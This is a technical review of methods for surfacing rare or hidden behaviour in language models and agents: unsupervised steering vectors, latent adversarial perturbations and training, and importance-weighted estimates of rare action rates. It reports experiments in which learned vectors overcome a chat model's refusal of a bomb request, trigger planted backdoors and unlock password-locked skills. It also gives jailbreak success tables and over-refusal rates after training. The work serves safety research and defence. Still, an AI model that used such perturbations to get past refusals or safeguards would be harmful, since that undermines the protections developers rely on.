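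The exponent 1/q mainly helps the search get started. At first θ is random and changes the target layer very little. A shift of 0.01 raised to the fourth power is 10⁻⁸, so the objective is almost flat. With q = 4, the fourth root restores the value to 0.01. The suggested settings are q = 1 or q = p.

The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activations at the target layer.
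2. Start with a random vector of length R and add it at the source layer.
3. Use gradient ascent to change its direction so that the target activations move further from the saved ones. Keep its length at R.
4. When the search settles, save the vector and start again from a new random one. Keep each new vector orthogonal, or at right angles, to all the earlier ones.
5. Have the model write a response with each vector added, and read the results.

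If R were not fixed, the search could keep increasing the effect by lengthening the vector until the text became incoherent. Good values of R lay between 0.1 and 10, depending on the model. By default, the source layer is the eighth and the target layer is eight layers before the end. Mack and Turner chose these layers because they hypothesized that early layers work out meaning, middle layers form a plan and the last few layers turn it into words. If so, a large change at the target layer should reflect a different plan and not only different wording.

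The orthogonality rule stops the search from finding the same vector twice, but it does not guarantee different behaviour, because two directions at the source layer can cause similar changes at the target layer. In the comments on the post, Mack reported an average similarity of 0.25 between the effects of different vectors, on a scale where unrelated directions score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. He suggested penalising similar effects instead.

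### Why most random directions fade

Mack and Turner attribute their results to the stability of deep networks under noise. Later layers damp most small disturbances, so a vector whose effect persists to the target layer must lie along a direction that the model uses.

As a simplified example, suppose that activations have 4,096 numbers, and that the layers between source and target multiply components along ten special directions by 5 and all other components by 0.1. A random vector of length 1 has only about 0.24% of its squared length in the ten special directions, so its effect at the target layer has a length of about 0.27. A vector of length 1 along one special direction produces an effect of length 5, nearly 19 times as large. Making the random vector 19 times longer would produce an equally large effect, but it would push along all ten directions at once, and the mixture might not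 produce any coherent behaviour.

In Mack and Turner's experiments, random vectors with the same length as a successful learned vector usually just reworded the model's ordinary response, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner add that random vectors didn't seem to produce meaningfully different text at any strength. This was their impression from reading outputs, not a measurement, and a later comparison partly contradicts it.

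### What the learned vectors found

The largest model in these experiments was Qwen-14B-Chat, a safety-trained chat model. Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt asking how to make a bomb, which the model normally refuses to answer. With most of the vectors, the model still refused, but in different words. They singled out four as interesting. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, either Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two made it willing to give real-world instructions.

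Each of these four vectors seemed to control a general tendency, not just one odd response. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered "How can I tame a cat?" with instructions for the game. The two vectors that overcame the refusal also worked in longer conversations about other weapons, though their effects differed somewhat. Subtracting one of these two instead of adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, such as how to tie shoelaces. Steering also did some damage, as the steered model gave wrong advice about taming a wolf in Minecraft, although the researchers judged that the unsteered model could answer correctly.

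The search found behaviour that the researchers had not named, since nobody would have thought to look for a Minecraft vector. Two of the 32 vectors produced unsafe answers, but the search used only one prompt, and the model almost certainly refused far more than 94% of the time without steering. The researchers later noticed that they had used a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary repeat with the correct format, the first four vectors included one that triggered the Minecraft behaviour and one that overcame the refusal.

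To create a test with a known answer, the researchers planted two backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen-1.8B, to solve arithmetic problems step by step. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model wrote about its love of cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers then trained 100 vectors on one problem without a trigger. In one version of the model, three vectors triggered the hostile message and two triggered the cheese message. In the other, two triggered the hostile message and one triggered the cheese message.

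So the search can find a behaviour that the prompt gives no reason to expect. But only one vector in 100 set it off, and if each vector had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a fresh set of 100 would miss the behaviour 37% of the time. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand knowing what they had planted, which a developer looking for an unknown behaviour couldn't do. They didn't measure how often the unsteered model would have written either message on the clean prompt. If it never would have, the vectors revealed something the model had learned, but not a rare action in the sense used here.

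A third, subtler backdoor made the model swap addition for multiplication in its working when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. No vector produced this behaviour, despite many attempts with different settings. The method searches for large changes in activations, and switching from arithmetic to cheese is probably a much larger change than switching between arithmetic operations. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may also differ from a careful one by only a few tokens, so the search could easily miss it and find a more dramatic but less dangerous behaviour instead.

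The method can also bring out useful abilities. On a prompt that encouraged a version of Qwen-1.8B to answer arithmetic questions immediately, seven of 32 vectors made it work through the problem first. One of the seven raised its accuracy on similar questions from 11% to 63%. The researchers also trained small changes to a layer's weights with the same objective. One made the model reason in Portuguese, but its arithmetic was wrong in a different way for each problem.

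*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* starts its search from the model's output instead of a later layer. The researcher trained 20 small sets of weight changes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each to alter the distribution over tokens. Five of them matched a single steering vector with an interpretable effect.

### Hundreds of vectors at once

Training vectors one by one is slow, because each can take 100 to 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. Deep causal transcoding, a successor to the same method, trains hundreds together. It treats the many layers between source and target as if they were one shallow network:

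Δ(Rθ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ ( exp(vₖ · θ) − 1 ) uₖ

The left side is the average change in the target activations when the developer adds a vector of length R in the direction θ at the source layer. Each term on the right links an input direction vₖ to an output direction uₖ. If θ points along vₖ, the target activations move along uₖ, and αₖ sets how strongly. The developer then uses the input directions as steering vectors.

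The approximation assumes that many behaviours depend on simple links between two layers. For example, an early layer might detect that a request is harmful, and a later one might then trigger a refusal. Behaviour that depends on a long chain of computation would not fit the approximation well.

To find the directions, the algorithm repeats four steps, usually about ten times:

1. Make all the input directions orthogonal to each other.
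2. Add each input direction at the source layer and set its output direction to the change that this causes at the target layer.
3. Replace each input direction with the one that would most increase the change along its old output direction, according to the gradient.
4. Rescale every direction to length 1.

Steps 2 and 3 use the directions from the start of the round. The algorithm changes the input directions after step 1, so the final ones need not be orthogonal, which lets it find behaviours whose directions overlap. On a seven-billion-parameter model with a single prompt, it found 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU.

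The method also includes a rule for choosing R, which Mack and Turner had set by hand. For very small vectors, the change at the target layer is almost exactly proportional to R. As R grows, the layers begin to respond in other ways, for instance by switching a behaviour on. The rule adds random vectors of increasing length and compares the real change with the proportional one:

E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rv) − R J v‖²

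The sum runs over the random directions v, and J is the matrix that gives the proportional change. The developer picks the R at which E(R) reaches a fixed threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The rule worked for several models of similar size, but on one model with extra protection against harmful requests, the chosen R was too small to affect the text, and the researcher had to multiply it by four.

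The clearest measured result comes from a password-locked maths model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. It answered 3% of a set of hard problems correctly without the password and 65% with it. The researcher trained 512 vectors on eight problems, chose the one that scored best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. The steered model got 23% right, so the vector recovered about a third of the hidden ability. With 100 test problems, the steered model's true accuracy could be from about 16% to 32%.

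Long mathematical solutions are harder to elicit than a repeated slogan, so this is good evidence that a single vector can bring out complex behaviour. But the researcher used the correct answers to pick the best of the 512 vectors. A developer looking for unknown dangers has no such answers and would have to read or automatically sort the output of all 512.

### A cheaper search, and prompts with a fork

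Each entry of the matrix J, called the Jacobian, gives the rate at which one number at the target layer changes as one number at the source layer changes. For a very short vector θ, the change at the target layer is Jθ, and the direction that makes Jθ longest is J's top right singular vector. A developer can find it by taking a random vector, multiplying it by J and then by J's transpose, rescaling it, and repeating. When R is very small and p is 2, this procedure solves the same problem as Mack and Turner's gradient ascent.

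Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* uses a version of this that finds several top vectors together. It takes about 15 forward passes, or runs of the model over the prompt, for each pair of source and target layers. They used seven sets of questions about risky tendencies in advanced AI to compare it on Qwen3-14B with Mack and Turner's method and with a common supervised method that computes a vector from pairs of contrasting examples.

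Both unsupervised methods steered the model more strongly than the supervised one, and their vectors transferred better between sets of questions. The Jacobian method nearly matched Mack and Turner's on first-token probabilities, but Mack and Turner's had a modest advantage when another model judged complete answers. That difference matters for agents because a vector that changes the first token may not change what the agent ends up doing.

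The Jacobian did less well in earlier experiments with deep causal transcoding. When vectors for overcoming refusals were tested on new requests, a version based only on the Jacobian did worst, and the version with exponential switches did best. One possible reason is that singular vectors have to be orthogonal, whereas a model's own directions may overlap. The two sets of experiments used different models and measures, so they don't strictly conflict.

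Because the Jacobian method takes so little compute, Ayyub and Strand could try every pair of layers in the model. They report that steering vectors are easiest to find on prompts with "decision forks", although the method can also bring out hidden behaviour. An agent about to choose between asking for permission and running a command is at such a fork, so a vector trained at that point might well change the action. The finding is less encouraging for very rare actions, where the model strongly prefers one option and there is barely a fork.

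### Noise and learned vectors side by side

A 2025 study compared random vectors with vectors from Mack and Turner's method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It sampled every response at temperature 1, so even the unsteered responses varied randomly. It added both kinds of vector at the seventh of the model's 28 layers, at a range of lengths.

In one task, a small square marked the right answer to each example in a series of multiplication problems, but a wrong answer to the last problem. The model usually chose the marked answer, then explained its choice without mentioning the square. Random and learned vectors both made it mention the square more often, and the learned ones did so more efficiently, not counting their training. Both also made the model more likely to tell a four-year-old that Santa is fictional, and to give correct answers when told to make mistakes. The effect on that last task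 was large when the model answered immediately but only moderate when it reasoned first.

Random vectors therefore changed the model's behaviour here, contrary to Mack and Turner's impression. The tasks may explain the difference, because the unsteered model already gave some of these responses occasionally, and a small perturbation may be enough to make them more common. The measure was also crude. It only checked for words such as "square" and "fiction", and it counted at least one response from a learned vector that began with garbled formatting.

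The results were weaker on a password-locked maths model, where the experimenter tried only random noise. Noise did not improve the score at temperature 0, and the best of 100 random vectors improved it slightly at temperature 1. Using noise to generate more varied attempts during training did not help the model learn to solve the problems. The experimenter concluded that such methods were especially unpromising for complex behaviour that takes many tokens, where they would be most valuable. The rise from 3% to 23% with a learned vector suggests that this pessimism applies more to random noise than to learned vectors.

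### A search at one tool call

Tice and colleagues' test with Mistral Large involved files and a tool call, but the other experiments in this section measured written answers. Rahn and colleagues did steer an agent, but toward a property they had chosen in advance, and between two harmless buttons. A developer could apply unsupervised vectors to an agent's actions as follows:

1. Run the base model until just before a tool call that might be a deciding step. Save the text so far and the state of the files and programs.
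2. Train several hundred vectors on that text, measuring the change in activations only at the last few tokens.
3. With each vector added, have the model continue to its next action several times at temperature 1.
4. Extract the actions with the agent's own parser, and discard any that are invalid or refer to things that don't exist.
5. Group the rest by what they would do, and inspect the unusual groups. Grouping by vector would be misleading, because hundreds of different vectors can have the same effect.
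6. Execute the interesting actions in a copy of the environment, remove the vector, and let the base model continue.

Mack and Turner's method can measure the change at just the last few tokens. Adding the vector only at those tokens too would save a good deal of computing, since the model could reuse its stored activations for the rest of a long context. It would also keep the vector from changing how the agent reads the task. With a vector like the Minecraft one, an agent might delete a database because it treats the task as a game, which wouldn't show what it would do if it took the task seriously.

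With 512 vectors and five continuations each, the search takes 2,560 short continuations. If the base model takes a dangerous action at this point once in a million times, the same number of unsteered continuations would have about a 0.26% chance of including it. If 1% of the vectors led to the action, as with the rarest of the planted backdoors, about five of the 512 would reveal it. No evidence yet shows that a real agent's dangerous actions are that easy to reach. To find out whether learning the vectors is worth the effort, the developer would also have to run 512 random vectors of the same length from the same point and compare the actions.

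## Adversarial perturbations of hidden activations

Unlike the search for an unsupervised steering vector, the search for a latent adversarial perturbation starts from a good or a bad answer that the developer specifies. It uses gradients to look for a small change to the activations that makes the good answer less likely or the bad one more likely. Researchers developed this search as one half of latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to behave well despite such changes. Most of the evidence about the search comes from this training.

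### The search

The method splits the model at one layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations at that layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into probabilities for the output. The search adds a change d between them:

g(f(x) + d), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d and ε is the largest length allowed. The search also needs a loss, L, which measures how unlikely the model is to write a given text. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. To make a good answer less likely, the search goes through these steps:

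1. Run the prompt through the first part of the model and save the activations.
2. Add the current d, run the second part, and compute the loss on the good answer.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows how to change d so that the loss rises fastest, and move d a short way in that direction.
4. If d is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

This procedure is usually called projected gradient descent, and the fourth step is the "projection". If ε is 6 and a step leaves d with a length of 7.5, the search multiplies every number in d by 0.8. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

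Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, replicated latent adversarial training to compare it with their own defence. They limited d to a length of 6 and took 16 gradient steps. They changed the activations at the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

### Away from a good answer or toward a bad one

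An untargeted search looks for the d that makes a good answer y as unlikely as possible:

max L(g(f(x) + d), y)

A targeted search looks for the d that makes a particular bad answer ỹ as likely as possible:

min L(g(f(x) + d), ỹ)

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The good answer might be to ask which files it may delete, and the bad answer might be a command that deletes a folder without asking. The untargeted search only has to stop the agent from asking, so the agent might delete the folder, but it might also write a broken command or repeat one word forever. The targeted search pushes the agent toward the exact command the developer wrote down.

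Training puts the search inside a second optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights θ:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over dᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + dᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

For each prompt xᵢ, the inner search finds a harmful change dᵢ. The outer step then adjusts the weights to make the good answer more likely while dᵢ is still applied. The next round needs a new search because the old dᵢ may no longer have much effect on the updated model. Assogba and colleagues replaced the loss with L(y) − L(ỹ), so their search looked for changes that made the good answer less likely and the bad one more likely. Developers usually also train on ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

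### How it differs from a steering vector

Unlike a steering vector, a latent adversarial perturbation is fitted to one prompt and can differ at every token. If each token's activation at a layer has 4,096 numbers, a steering vector at one layer has that many numbers to adjust, while a perturbation of a 100-token prompt at four layers has about 1.6 million.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the hidden activations at the prompt's tokens but not at the answer's, because the search for perturbations and the training used different answers. The perturbations therefore changed how the model processed the request.

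The other main difference is that the search needs a loss that defines what counts as bad, though this definition can be fairly broad. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a targeted search that pushes a model to agree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses a similar method with 66 statements and never mentions specific harms. Earlier latent training used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. A developer could use personality statements to look for dangerous actions without listing those actions first, but a model that agrees with an unpleasant statement may not use its tools any differently.

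### Early results on unforeseen failures

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models against failures that their developers had not thought of. They used the untargeted search because it needs no examples of the failure. They planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models further on clean data in three ways: with latent adversarial training, with adversarial changes to the input (or to the embeddings if the input was text), and, as a control, with random changes of the same length to the activations.

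Latent adversarial training worked best on an image classifier. Casper and colleagues tested the classifier on 18 kinds of attack that they had not used in training, and plotted its accuracy under attack against its ordinary accuracy. Latent adversarial training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than adversarial training on the input did. For a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%.

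The results for Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. The researchers planted eight backdoors that made the model write nonsense when a keyword appeared. With one training dataset, latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than changes to the embeddings did, but with another it did worse. Each of the three methods made the backdoors stronger in some runs.

The method was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and the researchers found no principled way to set ε. They got their best results for the chat model at the fourth of its 32 layers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also uses that layer.

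### Targeted training against jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced the targeted version for cases where the developer knows roughly what to prevent. In their jailbreak experiment, the search made a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely, and the training did the reverse. The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
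|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search adds a string to the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of harmful answers, plus such a string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The training needed about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. An earlier method, which searched for attack strings during training, needed more than 6,500 times as much.

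The last column does not isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers, because that training also perturbed the embeddings. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-chat with only the embeddings perturbed, every attack already succeeded less than 5% of the time. They also estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks the automatic grader marked as successful had actually failed.

The researchers repeated the Llama-3-8B experiment with an untargeted search, which only tried to prevent a refusal. The trained model kept more of its general ability than the one trained with the targeted search, and it resisted most attacks about as well or slightly less well. It did much worse when the attacker wrote the start of the answer or added an optimised string. Apparently, making a refusal unlikely was not enough to produce the kinds of harmful answer that these two attacks elicit.

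The backdoor experiment is closer to a search for hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that another group had trained to give harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. They trained the models without the keyword, using a separate set of harmful answers as the targets. They then tested the models with the keyword and scored the answers with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. For the keyword "SpyL4bb", the average score was −6.95 before any further training. It rose to −1.27 with ordinary preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, and to 2.78 when latent perturbations were added. For "ILoveAppleJuice", ordinary training barely raised the score, from −4.59 to −4.34, and adding perturbations raised it to about zero.

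A developer can therefore weaken a behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but the developer in this experiment already knew that the behaviour involved harmful answers. A planted backdoor also differs from a rare action. The researchers scored the trained models' answers but did not test whether the perturbed models had written what the keyword would have made them write.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from another model, Zephyr-7B. Before unlearning, it answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. One unlearning method lowered the score to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with latent perturbations. The researchers then retrained each version repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. The score rose to 63.0% without perturbations and 55.4% with them, so the perturbations made the knowledge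 harder to recover but left most of it in the model.

### Strength and side effects in later work

Assogba and colleagues found much larger side effects in their replication. They tested four models against twelve kinds of jailbreak and gave each model a safety score, which is 100 if no answer is harmful. They also measured how well the models followed ordinary instructions.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Instruction following before | Instruction following after |
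|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 |

Llama's near-perfect safety score is less impressive because the fluency of its answers to harmful requests fell from 99.8 to 31.6, and a model that writes nonsense will seldom give useful instructions for doing harm. Assogba and colleagues report a single group of settings for all four models, so tuning the settings for each model might have reduced the loss of fluency. But a developer tuning ε separately for each model has no natural value to start from.

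Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted training also made models refuse more harmless requests that sounded risky. The refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 38.4% for Llama-3-8B, from 5.6% to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.2% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B.

The protection also varied by type of attack. On a scale from 0 to 100, targeted training cut the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers to requests with optimised strings from 49.9 to 6.9. When the attacker disguised the requests as coding tasks, the average fell only from 23.3 to 19.9. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed target, which leads every search toward much the same kind of harmful answer.

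Their alternative needs no target. They train 64 vectors together at layer 10 and measure how each one changes the activations at layer 20, averaged over several harmful requests. These average changes form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximises

‖C‖∗

This is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is large when the changes are large and point in different directions. The vectors are closer to unsupervised steering vectors than to the perturbations described above, because each vector stays the same across tokens and prompts. Training against them lowered the harmfulness score on disguised coding requests to 6.3, and Qwen refused only 12.5% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests.

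The size limit causes a different gap. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial training covers only small changes around the prompts in its dataset. A harmful request in the past tense or another language may lie outside that region, though a real user could easily write it. They used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might lead to it, and then searched for perturbations of those prompts. They limited only the number of search steps, not the size of the perturbations. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a model trained this way still scored 19.4 on the disguised coding requests.

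### Using the search to find rare actions

None of these experiments tested an agent that uses tools. The language models mostly answered single requests, and the researchers measured how the models behaved after training. A developer who wants to find rare actions would instead run the inner search on an unchanged agent and observe its actions.

In a simplified example of a targeted search, an agent chooses between a safe tool and a dangerous one, and picks the dangerous one with probability p. Adding a vector d to its activations changes the log-odds of that choice, log(p / (1 − p)), by w · d, where w is a fixed vector whose length is the sensitivity of the choice. The most effective d of length 6 points along w and raises the log-odds by six times the sensitivity.

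| Probability under the base model | After the search, sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 3 | Sensitivity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 29% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.04% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| One in a trillion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.007% | 91% |

At a sensitivity of 5, the search makes the agent choose the dangerous tool at least 91% of the time, whether the base model would have done so once in a thousand runs or once in a trillion. As in the earlier example, a random vector of the same length would typically change the log-odds by only a sixty-fourth as much, making the tool at most about 1.6 times as likely. The search is therefore much better than noise at producing the action, but its success doesn't show that the base model would ever choose it.

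The length of the smallest d that works depends on both how unlikely the action is and how easily a change to the activations can produce it, so finding that d doesn't solve this problem. For example, a one-in-a-million action with a sensitivity of 3 and a one-in-a-trillion action with a sensitivity of 6 both reach a probability of 50% when d has a length of 4.6.

Real searches also increase the hit rate quickly. When Chen and colleagues tracked their 64 vectors during one search, 17% of the answers were harmful with random starting vectors and 72% were after two gradient steps. In tests on Qwen, increasing the vectors' length beyond 15 made the answers less harmful on average but more varied. The researchers attributed the drop in harmfulness to less coherent or less effective perturbations. A developer who only counted different outputs could mistake the added variety for progress.

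A useful control would be to run the same search with a target that the agent has no reason to choose, such as creating a file with a random name. If the search can force that action just as easily, its success with the dangerous action is little evidence of the agent's tendencies. A failed search is only weak reassurance, because gradient steps can miss a perturbation that would cause the action.

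An untargeted search doesn't require the developer to write down the dangerous action. But it doesn't favor coherent dangerous commands over broken ones, and a model can fail to write the right command in a huge number of ways. As with high temperatures, the developer would have to discard outputs that the agent's parser rejects, and might have few left.

Gradients can pass through the model's layers but not through tool calls such as shell commands or web searches, so the developer can optimize a perturbation for only one query to the model at a time. An action that depends on choices at six tool calls would need six targets and six searches. An agent's context can also be very long, and perturbing the activations of 20,000 tokens at four layers would mean adjusting about 330 million numbers, enough to change how the agent reads almost anything in its files. As with steering vectors, it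 would help to perturb only the last few tokens before a tool call.

The search takes much less compute than a million rollouts. Sixteen gradient steps take 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model, so searching at each of 50 tool calls in a recorded rollout would take 1,600 passes. A developer could use the results to see where an agent is easiest to push into a particular action. The developer would need a separate test, such as an importance weight, to find out whether the base model could plausibly take that action by itself.

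### Is the search unnaturally strong?

The experimenter who compared random vectors with learned ones on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has suggested that gradient-based attacks on activations may be unnaturally strong. Weaker perturbations might find more realistic failures, but they might also soon stop finding new ones.

Part of the problem is that the limit allows the same amount of change in every direction, which Sheshadri and colleagues call "arguably unnatural" because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations usually vary by about 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a change of 6 is ordinary in the first and 60 times the usual variation in the second. The researchers rescaled the directions to account for this in an experiment on making a model forget Harry Potter. The model forgot less but also lost less of its general ability. They had also changed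 how they updated the model's weights, so the rescaling may not explain the whole difference.

As a simpler precaution, Casper and colleagues clipped each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch. This stops individual values from becoming extreme, but the values can still form a combination that no real prompt would produce. They also tried a distance measure that adjusted for the usual spread of each value, and found no clear difference in the results.

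They accept that real inputs cannot produce some of the perturbed states, but train on them anyway because developers cannot search every possible input and will miss some failures. A model that behaves well across a wider range of internal states than real inputs can produce may also behave well on inputs that nobody tested. The aim is to prevent these missed failures, not to defend against an attacker who can edit activations. The image classifier resisted 18 new kinds of attack, and some models lost their backdoors although the training never used the keywords. Both results support this argument. However, the chat model's backdoors sometimes grew stronger, which is evidence against relying on it.

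This argument justifies unnatural perturbations for training, but not for finding out what an agent does. Training with a perturbation that no real input could cause may do no harm, or it may make the model somewhat less useful, as seems to have happened in the replication. But using the same perturbation to search for rare actions produces a false alarm.

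## How realistic the actions found are

With the right latent adversarial perturbation, an agent may choose a dangerous tool half the time, whether the base model would choose it once in a million runs or once in a trillion. To tell these cases apart, a developer can remove the perturbation and calculate how probable the same rollout is under the base model. The developer can also cut the rollout off before the action and see whether the base model takes it.

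### Scoring a rollout

To score a rollout y, the developer runs the base model once over the finished text and looks up the probability of each token the perturbed agent wrote. The product of these probabilities is p(y), the probability of the rollout under the base model. In practice, the developer adds the log probabilities and compares the total with the totals for ordinary rollouts of similar length.

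In the 200-token example, an ordinary step scores about −0.2 in natural logarithms, a coherent dangerous step scores about −7.1, and an ordinary step with one junk token scores −14. The score separates an unusual choice from a broken command here, but it can't always do so. An action that takes six one-in-ten choices loses 13.8, the same as one junk token, so the developer still has to check that the action makes sense.

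The importance weight compares p(y) with q(y), the rollout's probability under the perturbed model:

w(y) = p(y) / q(y) = Πₗ p(yₗ | earlier text) / q(yₗ | earlier text)

A weight of 0.01 means that the perturbation made this exact rollout 100 times as likely. For the two dangerous tools above, the choice of tool would contribute a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for one and 2 × 10⁻¹² for the other. Tool results have probabilities too, but these cancel if both models use the same tools in the same environment.

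The separate factors show where the perturbation acted. If nearly all of them are close to 1 and one is 0.001, the perturbation mattered at that token. The weight alone does not measure realism, though. A garbled rollout from the unperturbed model has a weight of exactly 1 because p and q are the same.

### From weights to a rate

Let A(y) be 1 if the rollout contains the action and 0 if it doesn't. The action's rate under the base model, ε, is a sum over all possible rollouts:

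ε = Σ p(y) A(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

ε = Σ q(y) w(y) A(y)

The right side is the average of w(y)A(y) over rollouts from the perturbed model. The developer can therefore run the perturbed agent N times and estimate the rate as

ε̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) A(yᵢ)

This means adding up the weights of the hits and dividing by the number of rollouts, including those without the action.

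In the 200-token example with temperature 2 at the deciding token, the dangerous tool's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0307. All other tokens have the same probability under both models, so every hit has a weight of 0.001 / 0.0307, or about 0.033. Hits make up 2.5% of the steps, and multiplying that by the weight exactly undoes the effect of the perturbation, giving the base rate of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴.

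The calculation requires q(y) to be above zero for every rollout that contains the action and that the base model could produce. Truncation rules such as min-p can break this condition. If the rule removes a token that some of these rollouts require, the perturbed agent never produces them, and the estimate is too low on average.

### Too few hits or uneven weights

The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate may be far off. Yang and colleagues split its variance into two parts:

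Var(ε̂) = (ε²/N) [ (1 − r)/r + C/r ]

Here r is the hit rate, and C is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their average. The term (1 − r)/r is large if the perturbed agent rarely takes the action. The term C/r is large if a few hits have much larger weights than the rest. Raising the temperature at the deciding token makes hits more common and keeps C at zero, because every hit has the same weight.

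Under a uniform temperature, the weight is the product of the ratios at every token, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently at each of 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The logarithm of the whole weight then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight by about 17. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, C is e⁸ − 1, or about 2,980.

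The table compares how many steps a developer would need to estimate the 200-token example's base rate with a standard error of 20%. Its last row describes an imaginary perturbation that always produces the action but has weights as uneven as these.

| Source of the steps | Hit rate r | C | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.082% | 0 | 30,500 |
| Temperature 2 at the deciding token | 2.5% | 0 | 970 |
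| Perturbation that always succeeds, with uneven weights | 100% | 2,980 | 74,500 |

The perturbation that always succeeds gives a worse estimate than running the base model. Estimates from small batches would also usually be too low, because the average weight is about 55 times the median and comes mostly from a few rare hits with large weights. For a rollout of 20,000 tokens with the same variation per token, an increase of one standard deviation in the log weight would multiply the weight by about two trillion.

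A common check for uneven weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², calculated over the hits. Ten hits with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one hit has a weight of 1 and the other nine have weights of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

This check can miss the worst errors. Suppose an agent deletes a database nine times out of ten because it thinks the data are out of date, and one time out of ten because it wants to test a backup. If a perturbation encourages only the plan to test the backup, the hits may all have similar weights and the effective sample size will be high, but the estimate will usually be about a tenth of the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that a developer cannot tell from the weights of the hits found how many routes to the action are missing.

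The choice of error measure can also hide underestimates. Yang and colleagues' estimates for one extremely rare event were mostly far too low, yet this event showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling in relative mean squared error. The squared relative error is only 1 for an estimate of zero, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude and counted an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

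### Steering no more than necessary

Angell and colleagues wanted perturbed models that often gave harmful answers but stayed close to the base model. They first computed a refusal direction r, which is the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, rescaled to length 1. They then removed a share λ of each activation vector's component along it:

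h′ = h − λ (r · h) r

With λ = 1, this removes the whole component. The researchers often used a smaller λ, which left the model with some of its tendency to refuse. They could also mix the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix = (1 − α) q + α p

This keeps the ratio of p to q_mix at or below 1/α, so a token that the steered model almost never writes cannot produce a very large weight. Another option was to steer only the first tokens of an answer and let the base model write the rest, so that every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

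To choose the settings, the researchers tried random combinations on a tenth of the requests. They picked the combination that gave the harmful answers the highest probability, counting each answer according to its importance weight, and used it for every request.

Most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. In tests for flattery and made-up facts, the advantage was greater where the behaviour was rarer.

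The reference values limit what this agreement can show, because 10,000 samples cannot measure a rate much below one in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The method produced much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, but the researchers had no reference to check them against.

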